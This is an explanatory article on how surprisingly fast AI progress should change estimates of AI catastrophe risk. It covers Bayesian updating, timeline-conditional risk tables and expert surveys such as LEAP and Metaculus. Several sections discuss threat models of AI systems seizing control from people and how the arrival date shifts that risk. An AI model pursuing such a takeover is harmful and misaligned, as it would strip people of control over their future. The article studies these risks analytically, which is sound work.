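# How faster-than-expected AI progress changes the probability of catastrophe

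## What does it mean to update a risk estimate on AI progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly in recent years, more than once faster than professional forecasters expected. Many researchers think that sufficiently capable AI could cause a global disaster, and some of them estimate the probability. When AI improves faster than forecast, many people raise their estimate, some leave it unchanged and a few lower it. Which of them is right depends on what the estimate measures and what each of them expected beforehand.

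### The basic terms

A catastrophe here is an AI-caused disaster on a scale that the forecaster has to specify. One common threshold is the death of more than 10% of humanity. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The word "potential" is open to dispute. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys the candidate definitions and discusses, among other things, whether to define the loss in terms of potential or of expected value, and whether to judge it in advance or in hindsight. A future in which most people survive under the permanent rule of machines is an existential catastrophe on many definitions but not a mass killing, so two people who expect the same future can report different risks if they use different definitions.

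"P(doom)" is a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, some people who use the term mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the figure at 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, puts it between 10% and 20% and told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a forum essay, recommends replacing the term with a more specific description, partly because a high figure has become a sign of group membership. Both complaints are fair, but a person's guesses can still be consistent or inconsistent with one another, and most reasoning about updates is a check for that consistency.

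Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, though sources differ on the exact threshold. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, and a "short" timeline is one in which it arrives soon. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, which might take months if fast or many years if slow. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. A paradigm is a basic way of building AI, such as training large language models on huge quantities of text or training agents from scratch with rewards.

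### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a probability. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

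Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI is on a fast path, with AGI before 2035. The forecaster also thinks a certain impressive release this year is 60% likely if AI is on the fast path and 20% likely if it is not. If the release happens, the likelihood ratio is 60% over 20%, or 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 4 and the probability to 43%. If the year ends without the release, the ratio is 40% over 80%, or one half, so the odds fall to 1 to 8 and the probability to 11%.

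Before the year began, this forecaster gave the release a 28% chance overall. The average of the two possible updated estimates, weighted by their chances (28% of 43, plus 72% of 11), is 20%, the same as the starting estimate. This holds whatever numbers are used. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, which says that the expected value of the posterior must equal the prior. He illustrated it with the confessor Friedrich Spee's account of the witch trials, in which judges treated an accused woman's flight as proof of guilt, but also treated her staying as proof, since the devil must have detained her. Someone who would become more worried whether AI progress was fast or slow is reasoning like those judges.

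### Why only the unexpected part of the news counts

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied this rule to AI in a 2023 essay on predictable updating. He had noticed that each impressive new model led more people to worry about AI. That makes sense for people who did not expect such a model so soon, but much less sense for those who did, because anyone who expects a piece of news should already have allowed for it in their estimate.

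His example used GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. A person is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". They put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not, so their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% plus 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, their estimate rises by 8 points to 50%. A person with the same two conditional beliefs who gave a scary-smart GPT-6 only a 30% chance would start at 22% and rise by 28 points, and a person who had been certain of it would not move at all.

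The direction of an update can still be predictable. The person at 42% thinks there is an 80% chance that their estimate will rise by 8 points, which is balanced by a 20% chance that it will fall by 32. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with a simpler example. A passenger on a boat heading down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. The passenger's risk of death starts at 8% and rises to 10% when no sign appears. Similarly, a person who thinks AGI is probable and disaster is improbable should expect to grow a little more worried as AGI comes closer. But the size of the expected change is limited. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will one day double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

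Many people have broken that limit, including Carlsmith by his own account. He suspects they gave a low number without asking what they would think once the systems they already expected had arrived. A reader commented on the essay that nobody has well-defined probabilities for what they would believe in every possible future. That is true, and Carlsmith partly agrees. He advises people whose old number was simply too low to say "oops" and change it rather than stay loyal to it. The limit is still useful for distinguishing the correction of an old mistake from a response to new evidence. When an on-trend release moves someone from 1% to 20%, most of the jump is correction, so it gives other people little reason to think the release itself was bad news.

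### Surprise depends on the forecaster

If only the unexpected part of the news counts, the same news can move two people's estimates in opposite directions. This happened in 2025, when METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a trend in the length of the software tasks that AI completes about half the time. If the trend continued, AI would reach month-long tasks in roughly five years. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, a forum essay, argued that readers were wrong to take this as confirmation of AGI within five years. It treated the trend mainly as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, because even then AI would complete only half of a set of unusually tidy software tasks.

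A commenter objected that the result had to count in both directions. If learning that month-long tasks were twenty years away would have lengthened someone's timeline, learning that they were five years away had to shorten it, unless that person had expected them even sooner. Another participant said that people who had given AGI by 2027 a 50% chance should lower their estimate a little, those at 20 to 25% should keep theirs, and those at 10% or less should probably raise theirs.

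So progress can be faster than the historical trend but slower than someone expected. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt judged that progress on METR's measure had been around 50% faster in 2025 than its historical rate, but he lengthened his timeline because he had thought a much bigger leap quite plausible. His probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 fell from about 25% to about 15%.

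In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reported that her January 2026 forecast of AI's software ability at the end of that year already looked much too low in February, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. She raised that forecast several-fold but kept her 10% probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Colleagues had told her that 10% seemed high, and the new model persuaded her that it was about right. A surprise about one measure may leave another estimate unchanged, and the chance of catastrophe is several steps further from a software benchmark than automating research is.

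### The estimate as a sum over arrival dates

Those steps are easier to follow when the estimate is broken up by the date on which AGI arrives:

P(catastrophe) = sum over all periods of P(AGI arrives in the period) × P(catastrophe, given that AGI arrives in the period)

The last factor is the conditional risk. The formula leaves out disasters that weaker AI might cause, which need a term of their own.

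The table's second column shows conditional risks from *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022), a question on Metaculus, a site that pools its members' forecasts. These are the community's figures as of November 2025. The other two columns are invented, and show one forecaster's predictions of when AGI will arrive, before and after a year of surprisingly fast progress.

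| AGI arrives | Metaculus conditional risk | Probability of arrival, before | Probability of arrival, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| 2040–2059 | 16% | 25% | 15% |
| 2060–2099 | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| 2100 or later, or never | not counted | 10% | 5% |
| **Total risk** | | **25%** | **33%** |

The total rises by 8 points entirely because the dates changed; the forecaster has learned nothing new about how dangerous AGI would be in any given period. The rise is therefore only as reliable as the slope of the second column, and the evidence for that slope is weak. The question does not resolve until 2125, so nobody who answers it is likely to see a score, and some individual forecasters think the slope is much gentler.

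News can also change the conditional risks. Suppose the same year of progress convinces the forecaster that the kind of AI now in the lead is easier to align than the alternatives, and they cut every conditional risk by a quarter. The total then falls from 33% back to 25%, its level before the surprise. If they conclude instead that the leading kind is harder to align and raise every conditional risk by a quarter, the total rises to 41%. People who disagree about whether fast progress is bad news often agree about the dates but not about the conditional risks.

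Carlsmith's estimates illustrate how much a change in timelines alone can raise a risk estimate. In 2021 he put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives a risk of about 8% if such AI exists by 2070. With that conditional risk fixed, his overall estimate could not have risen above 8%, even if he had become certain that such AI would arrive in time. He soon more than doubled his original 5% estimate. Most of the change therefore came from the conditional risk, which he had come to think was far too low for machines that exceed people in science, strategy and persuasion. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) contrasts the considerable work on estimating when advanced AI will arrive with the apparently much smaller effort on how the arrival date affects the risk.

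### Risk by a given year and risk ever

A change in when AGI is expected affects the chance of catastrophe by 2050 differently from the chance that AI ever causes one. A forecaster might be certain that AGI will arrive eventually and give it a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe whenever it arrives. If they move their expected date from 2060 to 2035, their estimate of the risk by 2050 rises from zero to nearly 20%, because AGI cannot cause a catastrophe before it exists. Their estimate of the chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe stays at 20%.

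If faster progress moves the arrival of AGI from after a given year to before it, the probability of catastrophe by that year must rise. If AGI was already expected before that year, the probability still rises as long as an earlier arrival doesn't make AGI less dangerous, because more of the dangerous period falls before that year. The lag between AGI and more advanced AI can matter here. Metaculus forecasters expected about 29 months between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The probability that a catastrophe ever happens rises only if AGI is more dangerous when it arrives early than when it arrives late.

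If the table's Metaculus column were a flat 28% for every period, the same shift in dates would raise the total only from 25% to about 27%. Even that small rise occurs because the forecaster counts only AGI that arrives before 2100, and fast progress has made arrival by then more likely.

Public estimates often blur the distinction between the risk by a given date and the risk with no deadline. An Axios article opens with researchers acknowledging some chance that AI kills off humanity "in the next decade", and that chance should rise almost automatically as timelines shorten. The same article reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25%, with no deadline. Faster progress gives him a reason to raise that estimate only if it makes AGI more likely to arrive at all or more dangerous when it does.

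Fast progress might alter the danger, or people's judgement of it, by several routes:

- An earlier AGI leaves researchers and governments less time to work out alignment and put safeguards in place.
- Fast progress now may be a sign that takeoff will be fast as well, or it may use up gains that would otherwise have come all at once later.
- Gains that come from more computing power may leave a different amount of sudden progress in reserve than gains that come from better algorithms.
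- The paradigm that is winning, at present the large language model, may be easier or harder to align than the paradigms it has beaten.
- An unexpected release by a rival may push other developers to trade caution for speed.
- Repeated surprises may show that institutions cannot anticipate AI well enough to govern it.
- The people who saw the progress coming may have earned more trust when they speak about the risk.

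## How much more risk do forecasters see if AI advances quickly?

The most direct way to measure how the speed of AI progress affects people's risk estimates is to ask them for two estimates, one assuming AI advances slowly and one assuming it advances quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, did this in mid-2026 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a starting panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, who answer surveys alongside about 60 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) and about 1,400 members of the American public.

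### Risk under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. In the ninth survey, or wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause one. The median expert gave these estimates.

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | Difference |
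|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points |

The institute summarises the risk as roughly five times higher if AI advances quickly, which matches the forecasts for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 it is more than twelve times higher, but this is a ratio of very small numbers. About seven of the eight percentage points of extra risk fall after 2030, so the experts think rapid progress this decade would leave the world more dangerous for a long time afterwards.

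The three scenarios date from LEAP's first wave in 2025. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant that supports human workers without replacing them. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans in most domains, writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. All three describe what AI can do, whether or not people have adopted it.

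Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. One critic called this close to AGI, while a co-author of the report replied that some panellists thought the scenario had already happened. The 2% figure is therefore the estimated risk if AI keeps improving, though panellists did not all interpret the scenario the same way. A forecaster who expects moderate progress would presumably put the risk between 2% and 10% by 2100.

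In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that speed raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever be large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to impose protective rules. The panel's other answers give that view some support. The median expert saw a 62% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, happens by 2035. The median expert also saw a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

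The speed of AI progress has a weaker effect on forecasts of more ordinary harms. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, an increase of about half. Cybercrime is already large and would grow anyway, whereas AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale of the main question, and the probability of one depends almost entirely on how AI develops.

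Nearly all the extra catastrophic risk if AI progress is rapid comes from AI. In that case, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, of which AI accounts for 10 points. If progress is slow, the AI risk is 2%, which is roughly 30% of the total, so the total should be near 7%. Other causes then contribute about five points in either case. This calculation is rough because medians from different questions do not divide exactly, but it suggests that the experts did not expect rapid AI progress to change the risk from other causes much.

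Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers on the smaller disaster, with medians of 62% and 70%, while the public's median was 35%. The first two groups have differed far more on mass death. In the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and superforecasters put it at about 2%. That difference is about as large as the one the speed of progress now makes to the forecasts of LEAP's experts.

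### The 23% figure

Combining the risks under each scenario into one overall estimate requires the probability of each scenario. LEAP's figures of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress are predicted vote shares, although Murphy and colleagues reported them in November 2025 as the chances the average expert gave each scenario. Two commentators on an online forum noticed that the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

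The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" can differ a good deal from the expert's own probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is only 10% likely, that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that 15% would choose it even if it did not, because people judge such things differently. The average expected share is then 0.1 × 80% plus 0.9 × 15%, or about 22%, which is more than double the expert's own probability. The institute said it would score such answers by squared error, so the expert's best answer is this average. If it had used absolute error instead, the best answer would have been 15%.

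Probably few panellists did this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted reading the question as a simple request for a probability. The published figure therefore probably mixes answers to different questions. The institute defended its design by saying that it can score a forecast of the panel's verdict but not an opinion about which scenario came true. It still accepted the criticism and changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

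The correction doesn't change the ninth wave's risk figures, because those were probabilities given a scenario. But it does mean that multiplying the 10% risk by 23% doesn't give the rapid scenario's share of the experts' overall risk.

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, handled the problem better by having panellists estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). This is the probability that the panel will reach that judgement, which may differ from the probability of AGI itself. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the probability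 of agreement at 80% and, assuming the panel does agree, gave a median year of 2050 and a 25% chance that it happens before 2039. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

In the same wave, experts and superforecasters raised their ratings of AI's likely effect on society by 2040. The scale defines 8 as a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 as a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Between mid-2025 and nine months later, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but barely moved among the public. A larger effect need not be a worse one, and 57.5% of the experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

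AI progress was also still surprising these forecasters. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take humans about three and a half hours. Before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### A forecast that came due early

One study of biological weapons is unusual because experts estimated how a specific AI advance would change the risk, and the advance then happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 top general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if, by early 2026, an AI system had matched the best of several teams of virologists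 on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The general forecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants did not expect AI to reach that score until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The baseline forecast should already have included the chance of the advance, so it indicates how surprised the experts should have been when the advance came. If the annual risk with the advance is 1.5%, an overall risk of 0.3% implies at most a 20% chance that the advance would come in time, and less if the risk without it is above zero. The forecasts were consistent with each other, and they implied a fivefold increase in the experts' estimate after the news. If sustained for a decade, the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% a year raises the chance of such an epidemic from 3% to 14%.

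The study gives a reason to doubt that a test score deserved that much weight. When the institute asked the experts to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise a living influenza virus, the median risk was 1.25%. This was slightly lower than the estimate for a high score on a written test, though it should be a far more alarming development. The experts seem to have responded more to the general idea of "much more capable AI" than to the details of each scenario.

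Hong and colleagues tested the missing step directly in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of physical tasks resembling the work of producing a virus from genetic material. Some could use language models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the language model group completed the core sequence, compared with 7% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The language model group did somewhat better on most of the separate tasks.

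This weakens the link between the test score and the risk, at least for novices, but doesn't eliminate it. Only a handful of people in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. It also used models from mid-2025 and didn't test how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills. It would be reasonable to raise the 0.3% baseline, but by less than the fivefold increase the experts had forecast.

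The experts expected safeguards to affect the risk as much as capabilities do, so in their view fast progress is dangerous mainly if it comes before safeguards are in place. In the influenza scenario, their median estimate of the risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against users who try to talk them out of their restrictions and the law also required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen both customers and orders.

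*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports higher estimates from an MIT panel of 272 experts, who judged 24 types of AI risk with and without practical countermeasures. Without countermeasures, they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With countermeasures, five types still exceeded 10%, including cyberattacks and weapons, and the centralisation of power. The panel's much lower threshold for catastrophe largely explains why its estimates were so far above those of LEAP, whose median expert gave 1% even for rapid progress. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a catastrophe for the MIT panel could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

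### Safety leaders and AI researchers

People who work on AI risk give far higher numbers. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in that field, the organisers surveyed the people due to attend, and 59 let them publish their answers. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. The median respondent also expected AGI by 2033, defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

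When the organisers compared each person's risk estimate with their timeline, people who expected AGI sooner tended to report higher risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in timelines would account for only about 6% of the variation in risk. With 59 people, a correlation of that size would appear about one time in eighteen even if risk and timelines were unrelated. The 2100 deadline explains little of the correlation, since every respondent's median date for AGI fell between 2027 and 2045.

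The correlation compares different people, so it cannot show how any one of them would change their risk estimate on learning that AGI was closer. Someone who is impressed by AI in general may give both an early date and a high risk without thinking that one causes the other. The sample is also heavily selected, because people who think AGI is distant or harmless rarely become leaders in AI safety. A wider range of respondents might have produced a stronger correlation or none.

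In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed a much broader group of 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5%. AI Impacts asked about dates separately, so the survey doesn't show how the risk changes if advanced AI arrives early or late. Its closest question was whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, and the researchers disagreed. Their dates also depended heavily on wording. They expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but every occupation to be fully automated only by 2116, even though an occupation is largely a set of tasks.

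### How far the answers should move an estimate

The median expert in LEAP puts the risk for 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. In a rough calculation simplified to those two scenarios, a forecaster who accepts these figures and thinks rapid progress is 20% likely would put the overall risk at 0.2 × 10% plus 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If a year of unexpected advances doubles the probability of rapid progress to 40%, the overall risk rises by 1.6 percentage points to 5.2%. Even going from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress would add only eight points. Someone whose estimate jumps from 5% to 30% after an impressive release must be using estimates of the risk in each scenario that are quite unlike those of LEAP's median expert, or correcting an older mistake.

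The smallest estimates are the least reliable because they can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In earlier work by the same institute, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage. It was one in 15 million when respondents were asked for odds of one in some number and given examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning. LEAP's 0.08% for slow progress by 2030 is the kind of estimate most sensitive to this effect, and the twelvefold ratio for that year depends on it.

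The eight-point gap may partly reflect a belief that AGI is more dangerous when it comes early, and partly a belief that after slow progress AGI may not come before 2100. The second belief could explain the whole gap only if the experts thought AGI had about a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2100 after slow progress, since a fifth of 10% is 2%. That would be surprisingly low for a panel whose median date for AGI is 2050, so the experts probably think a later AGI would be safer. These answers aren't enough to work out how much safer, which would take risk estimates from the same person for several arrival dates, like those the forecaster Eli Lifland has made.

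## Does having less time to prepare raise the risk?

The usual argument that an early AGI would be more dangerous than a late one is that preparing for it takes years. Researchers have to work out how to align systems more capable than any they can study now. Governments have to write laws, hire inspectors and negotiate with one another. Both need experts, who take years to train. If AGI arrives ten years sooner than expected, they will have ten fewer years to do this work.

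The surrounding world would differ too. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, discusses this in a rough note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The group imagined three scenarios, in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | One of today's leading American companies | Probably American, possibly Chinese; today's leaders may have fallen behind | The United States and China about equally likely |
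| Use of AI | Limited outside the software industry | A decade of spread through the economy | Deep integration, for some time already |
| Preparation | No binding international agreements, no major US government spending on safety research | Governments and companies used to AI and better able to adopt it | Twenty more years of strategic thinking and saving by people who work on AI safety |

Forethought thinks the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is quite likely lower if it arises later. More people and money will have gone into preventing a takeover, other sciences will have produced useful ideas, and takeoff will probably be slower. The effective altruism movement, which pays for much of the work on AI safety, has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

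### Serial and parallel work

Some preparation is serial, meaning each step has to wait for the one before it. A student needs several years to become a researcher, a regulator cannot enforce a law before a legislature passes it, and some faults in AI systems appear only after long use. Other preparation is parallel, meaning many teams can work on different parts at once, so adding people or money gets it done sooner.

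Suppose that making AGI safe would take today's researchers 20 years, including 4 years of serial work, which must be done in sequence. With ten times as many researchers, the other 16 years of work would take 1.6 years, for a total of 5.6. If 10 of the 20 years are serial, the same increase would only cut the total to 11 years, and adding more researchers could never cut it below 10. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If AGI is eight years away, having ten times as many researchers would get the work done in time with 4 serial years, but not with 10.

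It is hard to know how much of alignment research is serial. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report that they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them, which suggests that much of the work can be done in parallel. Stephen McAleese, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, also expects researchers to split up the problem and work on the parts at the same time, although each researcher may achieve less as the field grows. But training those researchers is serial. Forethought expects that if AI automates its own research by 2027, the safety field will run short of skilled people before it runs short of money, because new projects could not usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars so quickly.

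### Lifland's forecasts

The value of extra time also depends on how someone expects alignment to be solved, if at all. In 2022, Eli Lifland put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 50% and divided the other 50% among three ways things could go well. He gave 10% to alignment being fairly easy, so that common-sense precautions are enough. He gave 20% to researchers solving it through hard technical work, probably with help from weaker AIs, and another 20% to technical work that succeeds because governments and companies also slow down.

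Extra years make little difference if alignment is easy, but they probably help if it takes hard technical work, because the field has time to grow. Lifland was less sure that extra time helps with coordination. A longer wait probably brings more warning shots, meaning accidents small enough to survive and alarming enough to make people act, but the companies leading a later race might care less about alignment than today's leaders do. His risk estimates conditional on when AGI arrives therefore fall only gently as the date moves later. The last two columns of the table use invented numbers to show what happens if someone keeps the same conditional risks but comes to expect AGI much sooner.

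| AGI arrives | Risk if it does | Lifland's probability | Contribution to risk | Invented probability | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.8% | 50% | 30% |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.4% | 35% | 19.25% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 10% | 5% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.1% | 5% | 2.25% |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **50.45%** | **100%** | **56.5%** |

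This drastic change in timelines raises the total risk by only six percentage points. The probability that AGI arrives by 2040 and leads to a catastrophe rises far more, from about 21% to 49%. Even someone who became certain that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2030 would put the total risk at only 60%.

Lifland's overall estimate has little room to rise because he already thought there was a 50% chance of a bad outcome even with a fair amount of time. People who think alignment is easy also have little reason to raise their estimate. Having less time raises the estimate most for people in between, who think the outcome depends on how much work gets done.

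### The cost of waiting

Waiting is also dangerous because other disasters can happen in the meantime. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese uses a model to weigh these dangers against the benefits of waiting, based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. State risks, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, build up for as long as the world remains vulnerable to them. A step risk comes all at once with a particular event, such as the creation of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best people in practically every field. An aligned superintelligence could remove most other risks, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer.

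McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He also guessed that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for other dangers, he put state risks at about 0.003% a year, or about 1/300 of the reduction he expected from a year of alignment research. He put the combined risk from new technologies such as engineered pathogens higher, at about 8% over the century.

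Spreading that 8% evenly over the century gives a rough idea of how waiting changes the total risk. On McAleese's figures, a superintelligence built in 2030 carries a 42% risk and one built in 2050 a 22% risk. Including other catastrophes that could happen first, the totals are about 42% and 24%. The 20-year wait therefore removes 20 percentage points of AI risk and adds less than two points of other risk. Two members of Forethought separately guessed that moving the automation of AI research from 2027 to 2045 would add two or three points of risk from catastrophes other than AI takeover, such as war and bioweapons. McAleese was more cautious about the effect of waiting, because the risk from new technologies might not be spread evenly and could be growing.

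The model's weakness is its assumed gain of one point a year. McAleese reasoned that progress might slow because researchers solve the easy problems first, or speed up because the field is growing, and guessed that these effects combine into roughly a straight line. He called the figure very uncertain and argued that he needed only the right order of magnitude. That is fair for deciding whether to delay AI, but working out how far a surprise should move an estimate requires a more exact slope.

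In other forecasts, the conditional risk falls at different rates as AGI arrives later. Lifland's estimate, measured between the middle years of his periods, falls by about 0.7 percentage points a year in the early 2030s and by 0.3 points a year after that. The Metaculus community's estimate falls by about 3 points a year and then by 0.8. If AGI arrives in 2028 instead of 2033, the conditional risk is therefore about 3 points higher on Lifland's figures, 5 on McAleese's and 15 on the Metaculus community's.

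### An early date as a sign of other things

In 2022 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. A commenter said his own views were roughly what Christiano's would be if Christiano expected advanced AI much sooner. Christiano replied that he put about 15% on a "singularity", meaning something like an economy that doubles every year or two, by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He asked which of his views ought to change if his timelines were shorter.

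The commenter thought most of the disagreements would stand. But he argued that if Christiano gave the singularity a 50% chance by 2030, Christiano should expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments, less progress in understanding how AI systems work inside, fewer useful warning shots and a significantly higher chance of doom. To explain why, he described the future he thought Christiano had in mind. In 2035 people are still in charge, and they have huge numbers of cheap, clever AI systems that lack a few crucial skills. Minor disasters have already frightened governments into action, there are probably treaties, and the field has ten times as many brilliant researchers with at least five years' experience. The singularity is still at least five years away. The commenter gave that world a better than even chance of coming out all right, but did not expect that future to happen.

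An early arrival of AGI would cause some of the items on the commenter's list. If AGI comes in 2030, researchers will have had less time to study AI systems, and fewer of them will be experienced. An early date doesn't cause a faster takeoff, but the two tend to go together because both are likely if AI is easy to improve. A forecaster who learns from surprising progress that AGI is near should take into account both the lost preparation and the faster takeoff. A government that only delayed AGI by five years would gain the extra preparation but might not get a slower takeoff. Conditional risk estimates like Lifland's already include both effects, so anyone who uses them and then adds more risk for a fast takeoff is counting the same danger twice.

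### Misuse, rivals and who is in charge

A shorter wait for AGI could also reduce some dangers. If AGI arrives soon, fewer people will have had years of access to AI systems that can help make a weapon but can't help stop one. Forethought lists such access among the disadvantages of a long wait, but weakly expects the spread of AI before AGI to do more good than harm, partly because the same systems could strengthen defences against disease.

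There may also be fewer developers if superintelligence arrives early. McAleese argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that only a few rich laboratories will probably be able to afford the first superintelligence, and that their number will grow as computing gets cheaper. The newcomers might have no money for safety teams and would be harder for inspectors to detect. A surplus of cheap hardware could also make takeoff more sudden. On this argument, people are safer if someone builds superintelligence soon after it becomes affordable, provided that avoiding these dangers reduces the risk by more than the loss of alignment research raises it.

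People who expect a long wait for AGI also worry that China might catch up with the United States, which could push both countries to hurry. This matters a good deal if an early arrival is compared with AGI in 30 years, and much less if it is compared with AGI in 10.

Two members of Forethought estimated the chance of a related danger, that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources within the next century, assuming that people avoid an AI takeover. One put it at 24% if AI automates its own research by 2027, 20% if by 2035 and 25% if by 2045. These totals are similar, but in the 2027 case most of the risk comes from a coup in a dominant United States, where a sudden takeoff could give a small group an opportunity to seize power, while in the 2045 case most of it comes from China, which the same person gave a 50% chance of gaining decisive power by then. The other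 member's estimates were 20%, 14% and 20%. Both concluded that a future without AI takeover would be most valuable with the 2035 date, but said they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day.

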